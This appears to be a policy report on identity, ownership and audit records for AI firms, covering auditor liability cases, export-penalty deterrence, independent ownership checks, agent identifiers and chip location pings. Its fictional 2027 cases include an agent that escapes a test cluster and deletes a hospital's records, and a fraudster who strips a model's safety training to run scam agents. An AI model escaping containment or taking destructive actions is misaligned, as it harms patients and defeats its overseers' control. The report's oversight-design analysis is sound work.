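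| Application for a professional licence | A licensing board | Criminal charges, loss of the licence |
| End-use statement to support an export licence | The exporter and the Commerce Department | Federal prosecution, export penalties |
| Safety statements under SB 53 | The public and state officials | A civil penalty, for large developers |
| Customer's answers to a cloud or AI company | The company | A closed account, or fraud charges in serious cases |
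| Management's claims to a SOC 2 auditor or ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | The auditor or certifier | Loss of the report or certificate, lawsuits by customers |

A false statement in a private attestation can also lead to government action. A company that wins a federal contract using a SOC 2 report it knows to be false has misled the government as well as its private customers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that advertises a certificate it doesn't hold. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it gets an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

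### Whom does an auditor answer to?

An auditor who helps a client lie commits fraud and can face the same charges as the client. Carelessness is more common, and courts have limited who can sue over it.

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a New York rubber importer, and supplied 32 signed copies for the company to show to lenders and suppliers. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over $1 million, but the company was insolvent and its staff had invented sales. Ultramares, which had lent Stern money after seeing a copy, sued the accountants. In 1931 New York's highest court held that the accountants owed Ultramares no duty of care because it wasn't their client. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still sue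 for fraud, and Cardozo thought a jury could infer fraud from an audit so poor that the accountants had no real basis for their opinion.

English courts reached a similar position in 1990. Caparo Industries had bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then taken it over, relying on accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo said Fidelity had in fact lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that auditors owe their duty to the company and to its shareholders as a body, so that shareholders can supervise the directors, and not to individual investors deciding whether to buy.

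Many American states now go further than New York and let a lender sue if the accountant knew the client would give the report to a limited group that included the lender. A member of the public who loses money to a fraudulent AI agent would probably still fail in a suit against the agent's auditor, because the auditor did not know who they were.

Someone with a physical injury has a better chance of suing successfully. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. The passenger had never read the certificate, but his safety was the reason for the inspection.

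Suppose Pellworth's chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose. The SOC 2 report would be of little use to the patient, because the auditor never examined medical advice and such reports restrict who may rely on them. A testing firm that had carelessly approved the chatbot for giving doses would be much more like the aircraft inspector. The patient would still have to show that a careful test would have found the fault and kept the chatbot out of the hospital. To do that, they would have to learn that the testing firm existed and then get its records.

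### The certifier of the PIP implants

Patients have successfully sued a certifier, though it took more than a decade. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. European law required a private certifier to approve its quality system, and PIP used TÜV Rheinland of Germany. The fraud came to light in 2010. PIP went bankrupt and couldn't pay damages, AP reported, so thousands of women sought damages from TÜV instead.

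One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017). According to Brick Court Chambers, whose barrister David Anderson represented TÜV, the court ruled that a certifier with evidence that a device may break the rules must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. It also ruled that the certifier's role is to protect patients, but that national law decides whether they can claim compensation from it. Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court later that year.

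The French courts found more against TÜV. PIP had hidden the industrial gel from inspectors, but its accounts showed that it had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants, and none at all in 2004, according to *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023) from the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The auditors had access to those accounts, and the court held that the shortfall was a warning sign that could justify an unannounced visit. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had reasoned similarly two years earlier, and its press release (Cour d'appel (2021)) concluded that such visits would necessarily have exposed the fraud.

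DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the Aix court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, which comes to about €39 million. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports a later ruling that gave 13 women an average of €16,555. At that average, 13,000 women would receive about €215 million.

TÜV's liability was limited in time. In *Arrêt n° 299* (2023), the Cour de cassation faulted an appeal court for holding TÜV responsible for the whole period from April 2001. PIP had started using the wrong gel only in late 2002, and the appeal court itself had found that TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. A certifier in this position is liable only for what a careful auditor would have caught.

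Certifiers of AI companies currently face less risk of liability. The EU's AI Act requires outside certification for some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, and a patient or suspect harmed by one could use arguments from the PIP cases. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so no law makes its certifiers responsible for protecting the public. But the French reasoning about evidence would apply well to AI companies. If a developer's bills for computing power are far higher than its reported training would explain, the mismatch is much the same kind of clue as PIP's missing gel, and an auditor who had both figures should have to explain why they didn't compare them.

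### When does lying pay?

Fines and lawsuits deter a calculating liar only if the expected loss is larger than the gain:

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from lying

The loss includes fines, confiscated goods, prison and lost business.

Export controls look like a good test because the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes its penalties. These rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, and investigations led to 65 convictions in the 2025 fiscal year. Two cases produced about three quarters of the 2025 total, so the increase doesn't show that the typical penalty rose 20-fold. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, received a $95 million administrative penalty and a $78.5 million criminal fine for sales to listed Chinese organisations. The owner of a helicopter company had to forfeit $70.2 million in a fraud case. Indictments, which don't depend on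 the size of a few cases, rose 45%, from 112 to 162.

The convictions are also a poor guide to the risk for chip smugglers. Two are sealed. Of the 63 that the bureau lists, 28 concerned guns, ammunition or gun parts, and none concerned AI chips. Among cases against individuals, the closest to chip smuggling was Lin Chen's. He was sentenced to four months in prison and fined $5,000 over chip-making equipment for a listed Chinese organisation.

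Comparing the $324 million in 2025 penalties with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case doesn't show how much smugglers lose. The penalties punished other people for other conduct, and no court has yet sentenced anyone for the Super Micro scheme. The $2.5 billion is also the value of two years of sales, not the profit. The comparison doesn't show the chance of detection either, because nobody knows how many smugglers escape.

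Single cases are more useful because they show how high that chance would have to be. The table assumes, for illustration, that the exporter gained 20% of the value of the goods.

| Company | Value of goods | Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (wafers to China) | $17.1 million | $500,000 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Integra (transistors to Russia) | $6.7 million | $3.3 million, of which $1.5 million suspended | 40%, or 74% if it never pays the suspended part |
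| Indium (solder to Russia) | $96,506 | $180,000 | 11% |
| Applied Materials (chip-making equipment to China) | About $126 million | $252 million | 10% |

GlobalFoundries had reported its own violations, which the bureau rewards. Leniency reduces the penalty but makes officials more likely to learn of a violation, so a small fine isn't always a mistake. The table also leaves out legal costs and damaged reputations. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum in its 2026 settlement. That maximum is about twice the value of the goods, so a company that made a 20% profit would still come out ahead on average if officials caught fewer than one in ten such sales.

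SB 53's penalty would often be too small to deter false statements. If a false statement about safety tests let a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $20 million, a single $1 million penalty would still leave it with most of the gain, even if detection were certain. The attorney general would have to prove more than 20 violations for the penalties to exceed the gain.

### Liars abroad or without money

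Penalties don't work on people or companies that can't pay them or that courts can't reach. When the breast-implant maker PIP went bankrupt, patients could sue only its certifier. A shell company can lose only what it owns, however large the fine. Courts generally won't enforce another country's fines, and China doesn't extradite its own citizens.

Governments can still put pressure on the liar's suppliers. The bureau can issue a denial order, which prohibits anyone from dealing with the named company in goods under American export control. It has renewed these orders against Russian airlines, including Ural and S7, for flying American-controlled aircraft into Russia without permission. A mechanic in Dubai who might ignore a fine on a Russian airline has a reason to obey a denial order, because they need American parts for other customers.

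Denial orders have had uneven results. Iran's Mahan Air has been under one since 2008, and according to the bureau the case has since involved further actual or attempted exports of aircraft and engines. The order makes planes and parts harder to get and more expensive, but an airline with enough intermediaries can keep flying.

Removal from a market can work better than fines when the other side badly needs that market. China had long refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on its territory, and fining those firms wouldn't have changed that. In 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in foreign companies' shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect their auditors for three years in a row. In 2022, with hundreds of billions of dollars of Chinese listings at risk, China let the inspectors in.

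Several suppliers could cut off an AI developer or operator that makes a false attestation. Nvidia and the cloud providers can refuse computing power to a developer that lied about its ownership, and an issuer can revoke its digital credentials. App stores and payment companies can drop an operator that uses a false certificate. Refusing service requires much less proof than prosecution, so suppliers will also cut off some honest customers, who should have a quick way to appeal. Refusal also works only against people who still need something from these companies, and someone running an open-weight model at home may not.

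## How could these records work together, and where would they fail?

An investigator can use several records together, and one may fill a gap in another. Whether this works depends on who the investigator is looking for. The following three fictional cases are set in the spring of 2027.

Pellworth AI, a Delaware corporation with $2 billion in revenue, is testing a new agent. The agent gets out of the test cluster and deletes a hospital's appointment records.

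Tarn Bay Analytics is a new Singapore company. A Chinese developer controls it but has paid a Singapore resident to hold all the shares and act as director. Tarn Bay rents 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips from a reseller, which leases them from a data centre in Malaysia. If the data centre knew who the real customer was, it would need an American licence.

The last case involves an unidentified fraudster. They download an open-weight model, rent eight chips for a weekend (about $1,000) and remove the model's safety training. They then use agents, run at home, to advertise holiday cottages they don't own, and 500 people each transfer a £600 deposit.

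| Record | Pellworth | Tarn Bay | The fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | Its exact legal name and an agent for legal papers, but nothing about its models | That the company exists, but with the paid shareholder as its owner | Nothing |
| LEI record | Which company in the group it is, but not who controls it | The register's details again, with no parent company | Nothing |
| Filings under AI laws | Contacts, some owners and a safety framework, but not whether staff followed it | Nothing | Nothing |
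| Professional licences | Nothing, because nobody needed one | Nothing | Nothing |
| Export checks | Little, because its chips are in the United States | That the chips are in Malaysia, but not who uses them | Nothing, because a home graphics card needs no check |
| Providers' checks on customers | How much computing it used, but not which safety tests it ran | The shareholder's passport and the computing used, but not the Chinese developer | A card payment for a weekend's computing, but no link to the fraud |
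| Audit reports | How it protects customers' data, but not how it contains its agents | How the data centre protects its servers, but not who its customers are | Nothing |

The records work best together in the Pellworth case. The hospital's network logs lead to a cloud provider, the provider's customer file leads to Pellworth, and Delaware's register lists the agent who accepts legal papers for the company. It is harder to tell whether Pellworth took proper care to contain its AI agent. None of these records shows that, but comparing two of them could help. If Pellworth's logs list 40 test runs that month and the cloud provider billed it for 65 jobs, the state can ask about the other 25.

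Nothing in Tarn Bay's column looks wrong. The documents agree, and an officer visiting the Malaysian data centre would find all 1,000 chips in their racks and running.

The fraudster barely appears in these records. The best leads are the bank accounts that received the deposits, and those accounts have nothing to do with AI. The account holders probably lent out their accounts for a fee, but the banks checked their identities, so the police can at least question them. Since October 2024, British banks have normally had to refund victims of this kind of fraud, so the holidaymakers may get most of their money back even if nobody finds the fraudster.

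### When four records are worth one

Tarn Bay's reseller holds four documents that are consistent about who owns the company: a register extract, an LEI record, a signed ownership chart and an end-use statement. But all four come from a single claim by the paid shareholder. The LEI issuer compared its record with the register, the reseller compared the chart with both, and whoever drew up the end-use statement copied the chart.

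Issuers of legal entity identifiers (LEIs) routinely use incorporation records to corroborate their own. *Using U.S. Business Registry Data to Corroborate Corporate Identity* (Treacy and Okrent, 2023), a Federal Reserve staff paper, compares American LEI records with those incorporation records. A match shows that the issuer looked up the right company, but not that the information the company gave the register was true.

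Suppose each check misses a false owner 30% of the time. If four checks fail independently, the probability that all of them miss is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If three of them only repeat the first, the probability stays at 30%. Now suppose 1,000 companies apply to rent chips, and 20 of them have false owners. Each check wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants, and one refusal is enough to turn a company away.

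| Checks | False owners who get through, out of 20 | Honest companies refused, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 49 |
| Four that repeat the same claim | 6 | 49 |
| Two that are independent | About 2 | 96 |
| Four that are independent | Fewer than 1 | 182 |

Two independent checks do much better than four copies of the same check. Four independent checks catch almost every false owner, but they also reject nearly a fifth of honest companies.

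In practice, checks usually overlap only in part. If each of the four checks misses a false owner 30% of the time, and all four rely on the same source in one case out of ten but are otherwise independent, a false owner gets past them 3.7% of the time (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.0081). That is more than four times the 0.81% rate for fully independent checks.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about techniques for making AI models safe. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable. The same is true of ownership checks. Improving the register so that it misses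 20% of false owners instead of 30% would let four of the 20 through, while adding an independent check that misses half to the current register would let three through.

A check is independent of the others if a liar has to tell a separate lie to get past it. The form on beneficial owners held by Tarn Bay's bank probably repeats the shareholder's claim, so it adds little, but the bank's payment records show who sends Tarn Bay the $1.8 million a month that the chips cost. The reseller could also ask why a company with one director needs so much computing power. Two cloud providers that buy the same identity-checking software may look independent but both accept the same forged passport.

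Physical evidence is often the hardest to fake. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that the Chinese technology company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Outsiders learned of a problem in 2024, when the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC chip inside.

### What would have to change?

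Investigators can compare records only if they can tell that two records concern the same company. The Data Foundation's *Envisioning comprehensive entity identification* quotes a study of American employer records that called the lack of a common business identifier the greatest barrier to matching them. The study also warned that creating one would require a major investment and the government would struggle to make employers use it consistently.

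The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) already provides such a code, so much of that investment has been made. New York's AI office, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the audit firms could each ask for it on their own forms. Finance has made a similar change. *Legal Entity Identifier* (Powell, Montoya and Shuvalov, 2011) traces the discussion of a single code to the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. Since 2018, EU rules have stopped investment firms from trading for a company without an LEI.

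Models and agents need identifiers too. American regulators already keep a database of medical devices that lists each one's identifier, model and version, according to McKernon and colleagues. For agents, Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the scholar Werbach for two levels of registration. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, who is responsible for deploying it, what data it can reach and how independently it acts. Companies that chose the standard level would get legal protections. The fraudster wouldn't register at either level, but a bank could refuse to let unregistered agents open accounts.

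Records also need to stay accurate. A company with a genuine Singapore owner could pass every check, and the owner could sell it to a Chinese developer a month later. For chips, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which the Bureau could do under its existing powers. For companies, legislators would have to impose a duty to report changes of ownership. Recent US federal rules set a precedent by giving companies 30 days to report a change, though the Treasury has since exempted domestic companies.

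A registrar could add a question about AI to a form that companies already complete, such as "Does this company train or modify AI models, or run agents that deal with the public?" In Britain this would be up to Parliament and Companies House, and in the United States up to each state. Since the 2020 tax year, the main American individual tax return has similarly asked, near the top, whether the taxpayer dealt in cryptocurrency. A determined liar could still answer "no", but prosecutors could bring charges over the false answer. The honest "yes" answers would give regulators a list of operators, which no Western government has.

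A public body also needs the power to re-check entries, including some that it picks at random. If inspectors examined 300 random entries and found that six named false owners, they could estimate that between about 1% and 4% of all entries did. The Bureau of Industry and Security can't make such an estimate from its end-use checks. Legislators would have to fund the work and give inspectors access to bank and tax records, so that they could check entries against independent evidence. The American programme for dangerous pathogens already inspects laboratories to confirm what they report.

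Researchers outside government can do part of this job. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped the ownership structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny. But a non-profit can't compel a bank to answer questions, and it is unlikely to study a company as small as Tarn Bay.

Governments would also have to recognise each other's records, because Tarn Bay involves Singapore, Malaysia, China and the United States. Heim and colleagues consider international adoption key to oversight through cloud providers. In a comparable arrangement, the US Food and Drug Administration agreed to rely on EU countries' inspections of drug factories, but it assessed each country's inspectorate first and did not finish until July 2019. Skipping such assessments would be risky, because a country that accepts another's register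 also accepts its errors. If the United States recognised Singapore's entry for Tarn Bay without asking how Singapore had checked the owner, it would only add a fifth copy of the same claim.

A sensible government would start by requiring identifiers on existing forms and doing random re-checks, because it can do both without anyone else's agreement. Adding the identifier requirement could take months, while recognition across borders could take a decade.

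### Would the records drift beyond their purpose?

People who worry about a common identifier usually point to the American Social Security number. According to *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), an article in the Social Security Administration's journal, the government created the number in 1936 solely to track workers' earnings. In 1943 a presidential order told federal agencies to use it for any new system of account numbers. The civil service adopted it in 1961, the tax authority in 1962 and the armed forces in 1969. In 1970 Congress made banks collect it from all their customers, and by 1988 legislation required it of blood donors.

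In 1971 a Social Security Administration task force advised the agency to do nothing to promote the Social Security number as an identifier, and in 1973 a government report concluded that it was unsuitable as one. Congress kept adding uses anyway. In 2008 President George W. Bush made the number optional in new federal systems, where a 1943 order had required it.

The dates also show that other institutions came to rely on a weak check. Until November 1971 the agency issued numbers on the applicant's word alone, and it didn't require proof of identity from everyone until 1978. Banks were therefore collecting numbers that had been issued without proof of identity. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer put a sample card in its wallets that showed the real number of a secretary at the company. Many buyers assumed the number was theirs, and 5,755 people were using it in 1943.

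An AI identifier could gain new uses in a similar way. A government might introduce it to trace fraud by agents, then use it to block the agents of newspapers it dislikes or to control online content, as China does with its filings. A statute could list the permitted uses, but that wouldn't protect much against the legislature, which could change the list. Congress was responsible for many of the new uses of the Social Security number.

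One of the Social Security number's worst problems is that businesses came to treat knowing it as proof of identity, so a stolen number was enough for fraud. A verifiable legal entity identifier (LEI) avoids this because knowing the code proves nothing without the private key.

### Privacy, cost and false confidence

A company's address, bank, chip purchases and directors' home details may each be harmless alone, but linking them would help someone steal a model or pressure an employee. Agencies can reduce the risk by keeping their databases separate and sharing only the identifier and the answer to a specific question, such as whether a company's listed owner matches the bank's records. This protects companies fairly well but does less for an individual who runs an agent as a hobby, because any identifier tied to the agent is personal data. For hobbyists, a code that only a court can trace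 to a name would be enough.

New duties also cost small firms more relative to their revenue. An LEI usually costs less than $100 a year, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited frontier audit would cost at least $300,000. That is 30% of annual revenue for a start-up that brings in $1 million, and 0.015% for Pellworth. Governments should require everyone to have identifiers and answer simple questions, but require expensive audits only for firms with a lot of computing power or revenue. Even then, large customers may demand audits from every supplier, as many already do with SOC 2 reports, and the law can't easily stop them.

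A complete set of records can also make people too confident. The Malaysian data centre might accept Tarn Bay more readily because it has four documents, when it would be safer to see one document and ask about the company's funding. Registrars and auditors could mark each fact with its origin, for example "declared by the company", "copied from the Singapore register" or "confirmed from payment records". GLEIF already marks whether an issuer has confirmed an LEI record against a public source. The data centre would then see that all four of Tarn Bay's documents rely on the company's own declarations.

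### Would a purpose-built system do better?

Instead of adapting old records, a government could create an agency that licenses AI developers. In a scheme described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a developer would register and notify the authorities before training a highly capable model, and cloud providers would confirm the notification before supplying the computing power. Unlike a company registrar, the agency could consider the most important question about Pellworth, whether its precautions are adequate, and refuse permission if they are not.

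A licensing agency would be slower to set up and more expensive to run. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the first duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission costs roughly $1 billion a year. An AI agency with 200 specialists, at an illustrative $400,000 each, would cost $80 million, and it might struggle to hire that many. It would still need to know who owned an applicant. If Tarn Bay applied for a licence, the agency would probably start with the Singapore register, and the false claim would have another chance to succeed.

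Chips could provide evidence of their location that doesn't depend on what anyone declares. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least 26 milliseconds. A chip just across the strait in Malaysia could answer in one or two. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, and would have to extract the chip's secret key to answer from another machine.

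This would help most against smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had sent China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that pings would produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends backing up pings with inspections and making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. Tavenner reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

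Cost estimates vary widely because they cover different things. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considered hardware that could verify facts about AI training reliably enough for rival states to trust the results. The most optimistic experts it cites estimate that this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others say it can't be done.

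Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. In November the proposed Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, and Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia had told him privately that it could build the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia's trade association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible". By 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills (Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026)). The R Street Institute objects in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* that adding chip bills to the defence bill has prevented proper debate, and that tracking would give attackers a new target.

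The Chip Security Act might not require pings at all. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted regular statements from American-headquartered companies that all their chips were accounted for. A system meant to replace trust with technology would then depend on ordinary attestations. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March 2026 text still makes inspections optional and describes them only as "periodic". A smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, as the warehouse of replica servers showed.

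| | Adapted records | Licensing agency | Chip location checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for new questions on forms, higher for re-checks | Perhaps $80 million a year | Under $1 million for basic software, much more for secure hardware |
| Time | Months for forms, years for foreign recognition | Probably several years | Up to a year for a rule under the March 2026 bill, longer for new hardware |
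| Pellworth | Identified, but its precautions not judged | Identified, and its precautions judged before release | No help |
| Tarn Bay | Caught if someone checks its funding | Caught if someone checks its funding | Not caught, because its chips never move |
| The fraudster | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Even perfect location pings would not flag Tarn Bay, because the chips it rents stay in Malaysia. Whichever system a government chooses, catching Tarn Bay depends on someone asking where its money comes from.

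None of the three would stop the fraudster either. To catch the weekend rental, providers would have to examine everyone who rents eight chips, including thousands of students and small companies doing the same kind of work for harmless reasons.
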